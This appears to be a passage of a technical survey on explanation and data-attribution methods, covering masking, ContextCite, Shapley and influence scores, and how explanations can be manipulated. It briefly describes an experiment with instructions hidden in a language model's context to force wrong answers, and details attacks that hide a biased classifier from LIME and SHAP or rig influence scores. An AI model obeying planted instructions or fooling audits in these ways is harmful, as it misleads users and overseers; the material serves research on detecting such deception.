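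*New Faithfulness-Centric Interpretability Paradigms for Natural Language Processing* (Madsen, 2024) concludes that a method's faithfulness normally depends on the model and the task, so a good result in one setting is weak evidence about another. With masked training, the same methods were consistently faithful on the same datasets. This training suits models like RoBERTa, which learned to fill in masked words and are now mostly used as classifiers. Chatbots usually generate text one token at a time and have no mask token for it to use.

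The company Guide Labs extended the idea to a text generator in August 2026 with Steerling-8B, described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Pretraining replaces a random share of the tokens, from none to all of them, with mask tokens, and the model learns to predict the originals. The mask token therefore comes to mean "no information here" from the beginning of training. A token's score is an ordinary occlusion score, with the mask token as the replacement value.

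Developers can't add this to an existing model and have to train a new one from scratch. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training. That comparison covers the whole design, which also forces the model to express its predictions through labelled concepts, so it doesn't show how much masking alone affects performance.

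### Masking inside attention

Transformers allow a remedy that needs no retraining. They combine information from different tokens through attention, and an attention mask makes the network ignore chosen tokens completely, so nothing has to replace them. Jain and colleagues dropped patches from a vision transformer's input for the same purpose.

This leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the score describes the model in use. The evidence for it is good. Retraining on incomplete images hardly changed how Jain and colleagues' transformer reacted to missing patches, which suggests that it already handled them well. The attention mask was one of the two best replacements for text, and it gave the clearest separation in the breast MRI test.

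But an input with half its tokens missing is still unfamiliar to a transformer trained on complete inputs. Hase and colleagues found that training on masked inputs made their text models more robust even when they used attention masks, so the masks alone hadn't removed the problem. Attention masking also requires access to the network's internal calculations, which companies seldom give outsiders, and it can't be applied to convolutional networks, which have no attention mechanism.

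### Removing sentences from a chatbot's sources

Language models often answer questions from documents that a user or a search engine supplies, known as the *context*. Deleting a whole sentence from a document usually leaves a normal, slightly shorter document. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use this to find out which sentences led a model to make a statement:

1. Split the context into sentences, and delete a random selection of them. Each sentence has an even chance of staying.
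2. Calculate the probability p that the model would still produce the original statement.
3. Convert it to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear surrogate better than probabilities do.
4. Repeat this at least 32 times, and fit a linear surrogate with the lasso. Each sentence's weight is its score.

The approach is similar to LIME's, but a few dozen runs can be enough because most statements depend on only a handful of sentences. For example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 runs to explain an answer about the weather in Antarctica that was based on a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences were mainly responsible, and deleting both had about the same effect as adding up their separate effects, so a linear surrogate fitted well.

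They tested ContextCite on question answering and news summaries, using two small language models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. One of their measures was the LDS, calculated by deleting sentences instead of training examples. The LDS is one of the few tests that apply in the same way to both families of explanation, but high scores are much easier to get here because rerunning the same model adds none of the noise that retraining does. ContextCite had a high LDS on every task. With only 32 runs, it matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients, text similarity and deleting one sentence at a time. Attention-based scores came close with Llama-3-8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini.

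In another experiment, the researchers knew the cause in advance because they had hidden instructions in the context that made the model give a wrong or unwanted answer. ContextCite succeeded, ranking the planted text first more than 95% of the time, but an instruction that determines the whole answer is much easier to find than an ordinary piece of evidence.

ContextCite looks for sentences that caused a model's statement, whether or not they support it. The same distinction mattered in the search for facts in training data. If a chatbot makes a claim because it misread a sentence, nothing in the document supports the claim, but ContextCite should still point to that sentence. If the model answers from what it learned in training, no sentence should score highly.

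This remedy leaves the model as it is but gives a coarser explanation, because a sentence's score can't show which word mattered. Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of what remains. If a document reads "The museum opened in 1950. The library stood next door. It closed in 1998", deleting the second sentence makes it seem that the museum closed.

In long answers, ContextCite can also give a source a low score for a statement that depends on it. When it scores a statement near the end of an answer, the model's input still includes everything the model wrote before that point. Suppose the answer first says that the library closed in 1998 and later mentions "nearly thirty years without a library". Deleting the source sentence may hardly affect the later statement, because the date still appears earlier in the answer.

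## What does one score per feature or training example leave out?

A list with one score per feature or training example can mislead, because the effect of removing one often depends on which others are present. This would be true even if a mask removed information cleanly and a method measured the effect of every removal exactly.

### Redundant features and duplicate examples

Suppose the X-ray classifier gives a pneumonia probability of 0.9 if the hospital tag, the line of scanner text or both are visible, and 0.1 if neither is. Masking only one of them leaves the probability at 0.9, so occlusion gives each a score of zero, although together they raise the probability by 0.8.

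Shapley values avoid the zeros. Whichever feature comes first in an order contributes 0.8 and the other contributes nothing, so each averages 0.4. But very different classifiers can have the same Shapley values:

| Classifier | Output with neither visible | With one visible | With both visible | Occlusion score of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either feature is enough | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 |
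| Each adds the same amount | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both are necessary | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

If the hospital covered only the tag, the output would stay at 0.9 where either feature is enough, fall to 0.5 where each adds the same amount, and fall to 0.1 where both are necessary. The Shapley values are the same in all three cases. The occlusion scores differ, but where either feature is enough, a reader could wrongly conclude from them that covering both would not change the output.

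The same table describes training data if "visible" means "in the training set". Suppose two identical images are each enough to teach the classifier that the tag indicates pneumonia. Each has a leave-one-out effect of zero, although retraining without both would lower the output from 0.9 to 0.1. Data Shapley gives each image a score of 0.4.

A duplicate can also weaken a leave-one-out effect without reducing it to zero. If the one-parameter model learns the mean of 0, 2, 10 and 10, it ends at 5.5. Leaving out one 10 lowers this by 1.5, to 4. Leaving out both lowers it by 4.5, to 1, although the two separate effects add up to only 3. For linear regression, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, derived a formula for c identical copies of an example:

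effect of removing all c copies / effect of removing one = c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

Here h is the example's *leverage*, which measures how strongly its own label affects the model's prediction for it. Every example in the one-parameter model has a leverage of ¼, so the ratio for two copies is 2 × ¾ ÷ ½ = 3. The ratio is always greater than c and grows without limit as h approaches 1/c, where the copies alone determine the model's prediction for them.

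### Identical SHAP scores, opposite responses

People also use feature scores to predict what a small change in a feature would do. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that scores can't guarantee better answers than guessing if the scoring method has two properties, completeness and linearity. *Completeness* means that the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over a baseline, such as the training data. *Linearity* means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. The large class of methods with both properties includes SHAP and integrated gradients.

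For example, suppose two lending models use only an applicant's income, and the baseline is two people who earn $20,000 and $80,000. Each model's output follows a straight line between consecutive incomes in the table.

| Income | Approval probability, model A | Approval probability, model B |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0 | 0.8 |
| $50,000 (the applicant) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| $80,000 | 0.8 | 0 |

Both models give the applicant 0.6 and average 0.4 across the baseline. With marginal replacement, income therefore has a SHAP score of 0.2 in both models, and every other feature scores zero. Yet a pay rise would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B.

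The proof works in much the same way. The model can have any behaviour near the input, because its outputs further away can be adjusted until the baseline average produces the desired score. This requires a baseline with some examples outside the neighbourhood of the input, and a class of models flexible enough to allow the adjustment, such as neural networks of reasonable size. Someone who sees only the scores can't tell a model that rises near the input from one that falls. If they have a guaranteed 70% chance of recognising a rising model, their guaranteed chance of recognising a falling one is at most 30%, which is no better than ignoring the scores and randomly guessing "rising" 70% of the time.

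These guarantees have to hold for the worst model in the class, so the theorem doesn't show that SHAP usually misleads people about the networks they train. It also doesn't cover occlusion, which isn't complete. A user can correctly read the score of 0.2 as a comparison with the baseline, but not as a forecast of what a pay rise would do. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that similarly concluded from Shapley values close to zero that some eligibility criteria had no effect on a measure of survival.

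Their experiments suggest that the problem also occurs outside the worst case. They trained ten small networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, then tested whether attribution methods could answer two questions about changing a feature by up to 10% of its range. Would raising or lowering the feature increase the output more, and was the output unusually sensitive to it? They found the right answers by running the networks on the changed inputs. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, and a version of LIME that adds small random noise instead of masking, did much better on some of the tabular tasks. All the methods were close to guessing on images, but this is weaker evidence against SHAP because its scores came from hiding groups of pixels, while the questions were about single pixels.

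The researchers suggest running the model directly instead, which is also how they found the right answers. Suppose we want to know whether the output changes by more than 0.01 when a feature moves by up to 0.05, and we know that the output never changes faster than the feature. By their formula, trying five random values detects such a change with 92% probability and never gives a false alarm. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features, it takes about 20,000 runs to reach a probability of just over 90%. Running the model directly therefore works well for a narrow question, but it doesn't replace a general overview of the input.

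### Correlated features and retrained models

Another impossibility result concerns rankings of features by their overall importance across many inputs. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider three properties that such a ranking might have:

- It is *faithful* to a model if it agrees with the order of that model's importance scores, whether or not the scores themselves are right.
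- It is *stable* if it stays the same for every model that training could produce.
- It is *complete* if it puts every pair of features in order, without ties. This is unrelated to the completeness of SHAP scores.

No feature ranking can be complete, stable across training runs, and faithful to each model's importance scores if training can produce models that rank two correlated features in opposite orders. Suppose the tag has an importance of 0.6 and the text 0.2 in one model, and another training run produces a model with the reverse. A complete ranking has to put one feature higher, and a stable ranking has to put the same one higher for both models. Whichever feature that is, the ranking contradicts one model's scores.

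The proof is short because it assumes that two models disagree, and no single ranking can agree with both. Its practical importance depends on how often training produces such models. Caraker and colleagues argue that such disagreement is inevitable when two features play interchangeable roles in the data and the training procedure treats them alike. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. Correlation alone doesn't guarantee a reversal, though, since every training run may rank a strong predictor above a weaker one correlated with it.

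Averaging the scores over many training runs makes the ranking more stable. In the example, the tag and the text both average 0.4, so they tie. Caraker and colleagues tested averages over 25 models on artificial data with groups of correlated features. Within those groups, 16–19% of feature pairs changed order from one run to the next when ranked by a single model, and averaging reduced this to 3–4%.

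The ranking is then no longer complete, and the average describes neither model, since each relied on one feature three times as much as the other. Averaging also requires more training, especially when two features are almost equally important. Let Δ be the average difference between their scores and σ the standard deviation of that difference between runs. To keep the chance of a wrong order below 5%, the number of models must be at least

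M ≈ 2.7 × (σ/Δ)²

For two tumour measurements in a breast cancer dataset, Δ was about 0.15 standard deviations, which requires about 120 models. An option that needs less computation is to leave a pair unranked when the uncertainty ranges of its scores overlap. On the artificial data, this left almost half of the correlated pairs unranked.

### Summing influence over a group

Questions about training data often concern a group of examples, such as all the images from one hospital. Influence methods usually answer them by adding up the scores of the group's members. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) explains that this is appealing because researchers can calculate the scores once and find the most influential group of any size by taking the highest-scoring examples. However, adding up scores ignores every interaction between examples.

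Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) ran an early test of these sums in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets, for tasks such as detecting spam and predicting hospital readmissions. For each dataset they formed 1,700 groups, each with 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. Most were deliberately hard cases, made up of similar examples or of examples with a large influence in the same direction. The rank correlation between the summed influence and the measured effect of removing the group ranged from 0.89 to 0.99.

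The predicted effects were usually too small, sometimes by a lot. They are also too small in the one-parameter model with two copies of 10. The influence function predicts that removing each copy lowers the mean by 1.125, for a total of 2.25, but removing both lowers it by 4.5. Predictions for adding a group tend to be too large, because each new copy changes the model less than the one before.

This kind of error leaves a ranking of groups roughly unchanged if the predictions for different groups are too small by similar factors. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data to prove that this needn't happen. In that data, the predicted effect hardly correlated with a more accurate estimate, or even had the opposite sign. The high correlations therefore depend on properties of real datasets that the researchers could not fully explain. They also didn't test neural networks.

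Hu and colleagues showed that adding up leave-one-out effects can misjudge the effect of removing a group, even when each individual effect is exact. In linear regression, two similar examples with modest individual effects can have the largest joint effect of any pair, so a search that takes the two top-ranked examples misses them. Removing two examples can also raise a prediction less than removing the more influential one alone, even though removing either one raises it. Hu and colleagues had more success, including with small neural networks, when they removed the top-ranked examples one at a time, but this requires recalculating all the scores after every removal.

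Tests on random subsets are unlikely to reveal these failures. MAGIC's summed scores predict the effect of removing random subsets almost perfectly, but a random 1% of the data has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including both copies of a particular example. A high linear datamodeling score (LDS) is therefore weak evidence that a method can predict what happens when a hospital withdraws all its images.

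### When a linear datamodel is adequate

Linear datamodels also add up one weight per example, but their weights are the ones that best fit the results of many retrainings. Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) worked out how much error remains in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*. Any quantity that depends only on which examples are in the training set can be split into a constant, the separate effects of single examples, and interactions among two or more examples. The average squared error of the best linear datamodel equals the sum of the squared sizes of these interactions.

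They also found a way to estimate this error without fitting the datamodel, by training on pairs of overlapping subsets and comparing the outputs. For almost half of 1,000 test examples, interactions made up less than a tenth of the output's total squared size. The fit was best when the models were confidently right or wrong and worst near the decision boundary. However, this measure makes the fit look better than it is for confident predictions, because the total includes the constant term, which can be large even if the datamodel explains little of the variation between training sets.

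Whether one score per training example is enough also depends on which output the datamodel predicts. Suppose the log-odds of the correct label are −3 without four particular training images, and each of those images adds 2.

| Images in the training set | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 0.993 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.953 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.269 |
| 0 | −3 | 0.047 |

Removing one of the four images lowers the probability by 0.04. Removing all four lowers it by 0.95, far more than the 0.16 obtained by adding four such effects. Each removal lowers the log-odds by 2, so the effects on the log-odds add up exactly. Saunshi and colleagues suggest that this helps explain the success of the original datamodels, which predicted a similar quantity, the log of the ratio between the probabilities of the correct label and the most probable incorrect label. Using log-odds doesn't remove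 every interaction. If two images are exact substitutes, adding the second after the first changes neither the probability nor the log-odds.

### Scores for pairs and larger groups

An *interaction score* measures how far the joint effect of two items differs from the sum of their separate effects:

interaction of i and j = v(both) − v(only i) − v(only j) + v(neither)

The score separates the three classifiers with equal Shapley values. It is −0.8 where either feature is enough, 0 where each adds the same amount and +0.8 where both are necessary. For "not good", the score equals the extra effect of −0.7.

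When an input has more than two parts, the interaction between two of them can also depend on which others are visible. Scoring every pair in a seven-by-seven grid takes 1,226 runs of the model even if all the other parts stay visible, compared with 50 for simple occlusion. Shapley interaction scores take more runs because they average over which other parts are visible. A person would also have to make sense of 1,176 scores instead of 49. A training set of 100,000 examples has about five billion pairs, far too many to measure by retraining.

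Influence functions can estimate these interactions without retraining. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for the curvature of the query's loss:

change in the query's loss ≈ sum of individual influences + ½ δᵀ H_q δ

Here δ is the predicted shift in the parameters when the whole group is missing, and H_q is the Hessian of the query's loss. Because δ is a sum of one shift per example, the new term splits into a contribution from each pair of examples. In classifiers, similar examples with the same label tend to be redundant, while similar examples with different labels complement each other by helping to locate the boundary between classes.

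The tests covered six combinations of datasets and small models, with groups of similar examples. The new term improved the rank correlation with retraining in every case, by up to 0.67. It doesn't correct the predicted shift, which can still be too small. In the one-parameter model with two copies of 10, the query 1 has a loss of 10.125, and removing both copies lowers this to zero. The summed influences predict this fall exactly, because two errors cancel. The new term corrects only one of them, so the predicted fall becomes 7.59.

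An earlier method, from *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019), does correct the shift. It improved the estimates for linear models, but Heo and colleagues found it unstable in their tests. Combining it with their own term either made little difference or lowered the correlation substantially.

Developers who use influence scores to choose training data can select worse examples if they ignore interactions. Heo and colleagues selected 5% of about 270,000 examples to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, then tested the model on seven tasks. The average score was 63.0 with random examples, 57.3 with the examples that had the highest individual influence, and 66.9 when the selection took interactions into account. Individually influential examples tend to resemble one another, so choosing the highest-scoring ones produces a repetitive training set.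 The interaction method avoids this by comparing each remaining candidate with the examples already chosen, which required over three billion comparisons of compressed gradients for each task.

Pair scores have the same weakness as single scores when there are more copies. If any one of three copies of a tag is enough, masking two of them changes nothing. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* therefore replaces the linear surrogate with one that can represent interactions of any size. One version is a sum of a few products,

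prediction = Σᵣ Πⱼ (αᵣⱼ + βᵣⱼ zⱼ)

where zⱼ is 1 if group j is in the training set and 0 otherwise. For two redundant groups, the exact formula is 1 − (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂), which is 1 if either is present. With 24 groups, each product needs only 48 numbers but can include an interaction among all 24.

The researchers tested this on a task designed to have strong interactions. Small transformers learned to carry out a chain of additions. Some groups of training data covered the same step, and others covered different steps. The table shows the error in predicting the results of new retrainings (lower is better).

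| Surrogate | Fitted to 512 retrainings | Fitted to 1,024 retrainings |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 |
| With terms for pairs | 0.467 | 0.348 |
| With terms for pairs and triples | 0.510 | 0.342 |
| Tensor network (better of two versions) | 0.148 | 0.071 |

Doubling the number of retrainings hardly helped the linear surrogate, which suggests that the problem was its form rather than too little data. On an ordinary news classification task, the tensor network's advantage almost disappeared. The median error in the estimated Shapley values was 0.329 for the best tensor network and 0.356 for the linear surrogate. Even with only 24 groups, this approach needs hundreds of retrainings, so for a large language model it is practical only for a few data sources, not for individual examples.

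## Do the explanations repeat, agree with each other and resist manipulation?

Occlusion gives the same scores every time because it runs a fixed model on a fixed list of masked inputs. RISE, LIME and KernelSHAP usually draw their masks at random, so two runs on the same model and input can give different explanations.

### Random masks and uneven models

Suppose we estimate the Shapley values for "not good" by drawing random orders. In each order, "good" contributes either −0.3 or +0.4. The correct average is +0.05, but the standard deviation is 0.35, seven times as large. With 10 random orders, the estimate has the wrong sign in 38% of runs. This falls to 7% with 100 orders and about 2% with 200. "Not" contributes either −0.1 or −0.8, so its estimate has the correct sign even with one order.

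The typical error of such an average is σ/√M, where σ is the standard deviation of one draw and M is the number of draws. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many draws. No fixed number of draws is enough for every feature, because a small score needs a more precise estimate than a large one.

In *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2022) describe a simple way to measure this variation by explaining the same input several times and calculating the variance of each feature's score. They distinguish this variation from a second source of instability, which using more masks can't remove. Two patients with similar cholesterol and sodium levels and the same diagnosis may have different top-ranked features because the model's decision boundary, the line between one diagnosis and the other, bends sharply near them.

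Hill and colleagues estimate both kinds of uncertainty together by sampling points on the decision boundary and measuring the distances between them along it. If these distances are much longer than straight lines between the points, the boundary is winding, and the explanation for one patient is a less reliable guide to the explanation for a similar patient. Differences between similar patients' explanations aren't necessarily errors, because faithful explanations should differ if the model treats the patients differently.

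### Damping, checkpoints and compression

Influence scores depend on settings the user must choose. Changing the damping, a constant λ added to the curvature, can reverse the ranking of training examples. Suppose the training loss has a curvature of 2 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and the query's gradient is 1 in both. Training example A has a gradient of 2 in the high-curvature direction only, and training example B has a gradient of 0.1 in the low-curvature direction only.

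| Damping | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 / 2.01 = 0.995 | 0.1 / 0.02 = 5 |
| 1 | 2 / 3 = 0.667 | 0.1 / 1.01 = 0.099 |

With light damping B has five times the influence of A, and with heavy damping A has almost seven times the influence of B.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, tested how much such settings matter. They varied the settings of influence functions, TracIn, TRAK and LoGra (which compresses gradients for large models), and compared the predictions with 50 retrained models using the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They did not measure how many examples changed places in the ranking. In one case, raising the damping of an influence function from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS.

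The choice of checkpoint also mattered. Gradients from the fifth pass through the data gave the best LDS for a small network on handwritten digits but did poorly for a larger network on photographs. Longer training sometimes lowered the LDS, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

One setting can also change the effect of another. Park and colleagues had found that TRAK sometimes did worse when it kept more numbers from each gradient, although this preserves more information. Wang and colleagues traced this to damping, which TRAK sets to zero by default. Keeping more numbers makes TRAK's curvature matrix harder to invert reliably. Once they tuned the damping, keeping more numbers improved TRAK's results.

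Tuning by LDS means retraining many models, so Wang and colleagues derived an indicator that needs only the trained model:

ξ = t₂ / √(t₁t₃), where tₖ = gᵀ(F + λI)⁻ᵏFg

Here g is the gradient of the query's output and F is an approximation to the Hessian. The indicator lies between 0 and 1 and approaches 1 as the damping λ grows. The researchers tested it in six settings covering four combinations of data and model. Choosing the λ that brought the indicator's average over several queries closest to 0.5 generally gave a much higher LDS than no damping, and often one close to the best available. The researchers chose 0.5 because it worked; the theory doesn't single it out.

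Sindlinger and colleagues compressed the gradients in two ways and found that the choice of approximation can also change an influence ranking. A ranking is therefore hard to interpret or repeat unless researchers report the damping, checkpoint and compression they used.

### When feature explanations disagree

Different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues named this the *disagreement problem* in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of the data scientists they interviewed, 84% had encountered it in their daily work.

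Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, give the example of a neural network that predicted diabetes for one patient. Plain gradients ranked family history of diabetes highest, while SHAP ranked glucose highest. SHAP counted the patient's body mass index as evidence against diabetes, but LIME and integrated gradients counted it as evidence for diabetes.

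Krishna and colleagues measure agreement in several ways, including the share of top-ranked features that two explanations have in common and the share that also have the same sign. For "not good", occlusion gives scores of −0.8 and −0.3, while the Shapley values are −0.45 and +0.05. Both methods rank the words in the same order, but they agree only on the sign of "not".

Both sets of scores are correct, because they measure different things. Influence methods can disagree for the same reason. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On Sample Based Explanation Methods for NLP*, call TracIn arguably unfaithful to the final model, because some of the checkpoints it uses may be far from that model. This criticism is fair only if the goal is to explain the final model, not the training run.

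Disagreement between two explanations is evidence of error only when both are supposed to estimate the same quantity. For example, if two KernelSHAP runs with the same settings give a feature opposite signs, at least one of them is wrong. LIME and occlusion estimate different quantities, so a user who gets opposite signs from them has to decide which quantity matters before choosing a score to rely on.

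Agreement between explanations is weak evidence that they are faithful. Two methods that both replace missing patches with grey can agree because the grey patches distort the model's output in the same way. Developers can also train a model so that its explanations agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats disagreement between explanations as something to control during training. A model trained this way may be simpler and easier to explain, but the agreement isn't evidence of that, because the model was trained partly to produce it.

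### Twelve ways to rank training examples

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, November 2026) compared 12 ways of ranking a language model's training examples. Four used gradients, three used the model's internal states, three counted shared words, and two compared texts using separate embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning. The researchers fine-tuned seven base models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on five datasets and ranked 1,000 random documents for each combination of model and dataset.

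Methods tended to agree only when they used the same kind of information. For example, the rank correlation between gradient-based and embedding-based methods was negligible. This pattern changed little across base models, so it probably isn't specific to one model.

They also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods were of the same kind. When the methods were of different kinds, accuracy exceeded 65% only if one was based on shared words and the other on embeddings.

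Gradient similarity and influence functions did well on this test even though the average correlation between their full rankings was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that one method may still be a useful substitute for another with a different overall ranking, because the two can agree on the relative importance of individual documents.

The arithmetic suggests a less encouraging explanation. Without ties, Kendall's rank correlation τ depends only on the share of pairs that two methods put in the same order:

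τ = 2 × share of pairs in the same order − 1

If the methods put 75% of pairs in the same order, τ is 0.5, well above zero. But the prediction test fits a separate weight for each query, and that weight can be negative, so a method that ranks every pair backwards would count as a perfect predictor. Accuracy can be high while the average correlation is near zero if the methods agree on some queries and reverse each other's order on others. Anyone who used one method in place of the other would need to know which queries were reversed.

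Examples that the researchers read by hand help explain why different kinds of methods disagree. BM25, which matches words, often picked up prompt templates that many training examples shared. Methods based on gradients, internal states and embeddings sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with answers about the model's knowledge cutoff. The topics were unrelated, but both kinds of response were similar in not being directly about solving a task. The researchers didn't remove any examples and retrain, so the study doesn't show which rankings are accurate.

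With so many methods to choose from, someone could also pick the one that supports a claim they already want to make. Schoenegger and Roth warn of this selective use, which doesn't require interfering with the model or its data.

### Hiding a biased classifier from LIME and SHAP

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that the owner of a biased classifier can make it look unbiased. Their classifier detects whether an input is real or one of the altered inputs that LIME and SHAP create, then applies a biased rule to real inputs and a harmless rule to altered ones. People receive biased decisions, but the explanations mostly describe the harmless rule.

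The researchers tested this on data about criminal defendants (COMPAS), crime rates in American communities and German loan applicants. The biased rule used only race or gender, while the harmless rule used a decoy feature. The decoy was an artificial feature unrelated to race in the first two datasets and an ordinary loan feature in the German data. The table shows how often the decoy replaced race or gender as the top-ranked feature, and how often the version built to fool SHAP made the same decision as the biased rule on real cases.

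| Dataset | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Same decision as the biased rule (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The version built to fool LIME made the same decision as the biased rule every time. The version built to fool SHAP made different decisions in 9% to 25% of real cases, because its detector mistook some of them for altered inputs. SHAP was also harder to fool when the harmless rule combined two decoys. The attack then removed race from first place in only 67% of explanations for COMPAS and 71% for the communities data.

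The trick works only if the detector is good enough. Slack and colleagues measured detector accuracy on COMPAS with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector. LIME was very vulnerable once the score passed 0.8. SHAP's explanations began to change at about 0.45, but hiding race completely required a very accurate detector. Replacement values that look more like real data should therefore make concealment harder. Changing how LIME weights its altered copies didn't help, and using zeros as SHAP's replacement values made the deception more effective.

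### AXE checks explanations against real cases

Rawal and colleagues designed a test called AXE that never runs the model on altered inputs, so the classifier has no chance to switch rules:

1. Take the features that an explanation ranks highest for one case.
2. Find the real cases with the most similar values for those features.
3. Predict the model's decision from its decisions on these neighbours.
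4. Repeat this for every case in the dataset, and count how often the prediction is right.

If a classifier's decisions depend only on race, cases with the same race will get the same decision, while cases that match only on the decoy feature often won't. By this measure of consistency, explanations that listed race scored 0.99 and explanations that listed the decoy scored 0.74 for one COMPAS classifier built to fool LIME.

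The researchers built ten deceptive classifiers using the method of Slack and colleagues. AXE gave the correct explanation a higher score than the decoys every time. They compared AXE with two older tests that alter either the most or the least important features and measure how the output changes. The error rate across those two tests was 50%.

That is good evidence that AXE can defeat this particular deception, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers wrote the competing explanations by hand, with a single important feature in each. All the classifiers made yes-or-no decisions from tables of data. In photographs, similar pixel values may be a poor guide to whether two images are alike in any way that matters.

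AXE also measures whether a feature predicts the model's decisions, not whether the model uses it. If the hospital tag and the scanner text always appear together, an explanation that names the text will score as well as one that names the tag, even if the classifier ignores the text. An owner could exploit this by choosing a decoy that is strongly correlated with race, such as a postcode in a segregated city.

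### Choosing a model to change influence scores

Whoever trains a model can manipulate its influence scores without changing the data or the formula. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) describes a hypothetical market that pays more for influential examples, where the trainer secretly works with a seller. The trainer looks for parameters close to those from honest training that rank the seller's example above competing examples. The trainer has many models to choose from, because models with similar accuracy often have different influential examples.

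Yadav and colleagues tested this manipulation on classifiers for three sets of photographs, using logistic regression on features from an existing network. When they allowed accuracy to fall by up to three percentage points, they moved 64% to 88% of randomly chosen examples to first place in the influence ranking. Giving an example more weight in training never moved it to first place. They also proved that, for some datasets, a particular example can't be near the top under any logistic regression model.

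A cruder method is to multiply all the parameters by the same positive number. For the yes-or-no classifiers tested, this changes the model's confidence but none of its decisions. It also changes the gradients, which in logistic regression are proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct label. Suppose two examples have p = 0.73 and p = 0.55. Tripling the parameters raises these to 0.95 and 0.65, so 1 − p falls from 0.27 to 0.05 for the first example but only from 0.45 to 0.35 for the second. Some developers use influence scores to reweight training data so that the next model is fairer. In that setting, scaling the parameters widened the gap between groups in the share of favourable decisions by up to 16 percentage points.

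Yadav and colleagues suggest requiring cryptographic proof of honest training, or checking that the model is at a minimum of its training loss. The loss check would catch the scaled model, but it is less useful for large neural networks, which often don't reach a minimum even with honest training.

### Paying authors by influence

Ordinary training can distort influence scores in a similar way. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) studied proposals to pay authors according to their influence on a language model's output. The researchers trained a small model on 20 popular public-domain books and treated 15 as the work of authors who had to be paid. An independent party used the real model and data to calculate the scores, which the developer couldn't see.

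The developer then trained the model further on the authors' books while making it partly forget the free ones. Gradients are smaller for examples a model has learned well than for those it is forgetting, so the influence scores shifted towards the free books. With TRAK, the authors' share of each dollar fell from $0.72 to $0.26, and the average drop across five ways of dividing the books was 62.5%. With LoGra, the share fell by 16.7%.

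Keating and colleagues argue that the developer got more value from the authors while paying them less. The evidence that it got more value is mixed. Another language model recognised which book the output resembled in 82% of cases, up from 67%. But the developer's model became less accurate at predicting the next token in unseen passages by the authors, falling from 68% to 48%. Under a milder version of the attack, accuracy fell only to 58%, and the authors' share under TRAK still dropped by 35.8%. These are early results on one small model, but they show why a finished model's sensitivity to an example is a poor measure of what the example's author contributed.

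### Manipulation by data suppliers

Data suppliers can manipulate influence scores too, and they need less control. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) consider a developer who regularly buys data and pays for the highest-scoring examples. A dishonest supplier makes small changes to real examples before selling them. The supplier can't see the rest of the training data, the model's parameters or the scores.

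In one version of the attack, the supplier must know what kind of data and training procedure the developer uses. The supplier trains imitation models and adjusts the examples until they score highly on those models. In the other version, the supplier needs only to query the previous model, and changes examples to make them difficult for it, because outliers tend to have more influence. In tests on images and text, the first version raised the supplier's payment to between 200% and 456% of its normal level, and the second to between 185% and 643%. Both versions assume that most of the training data stay the same from one round to the next.

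*Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) also studies sellers who alter only their own data, without working together or knowing the exact scoring method. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (2025) shows that a participant can change its Shapley value without altering any examples, by misreporting which data it used in the retraining runs. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) found that participants can manipulate attribution without harming the model's overall performance, so checking accuracy wouldn't reveal the manipulation.

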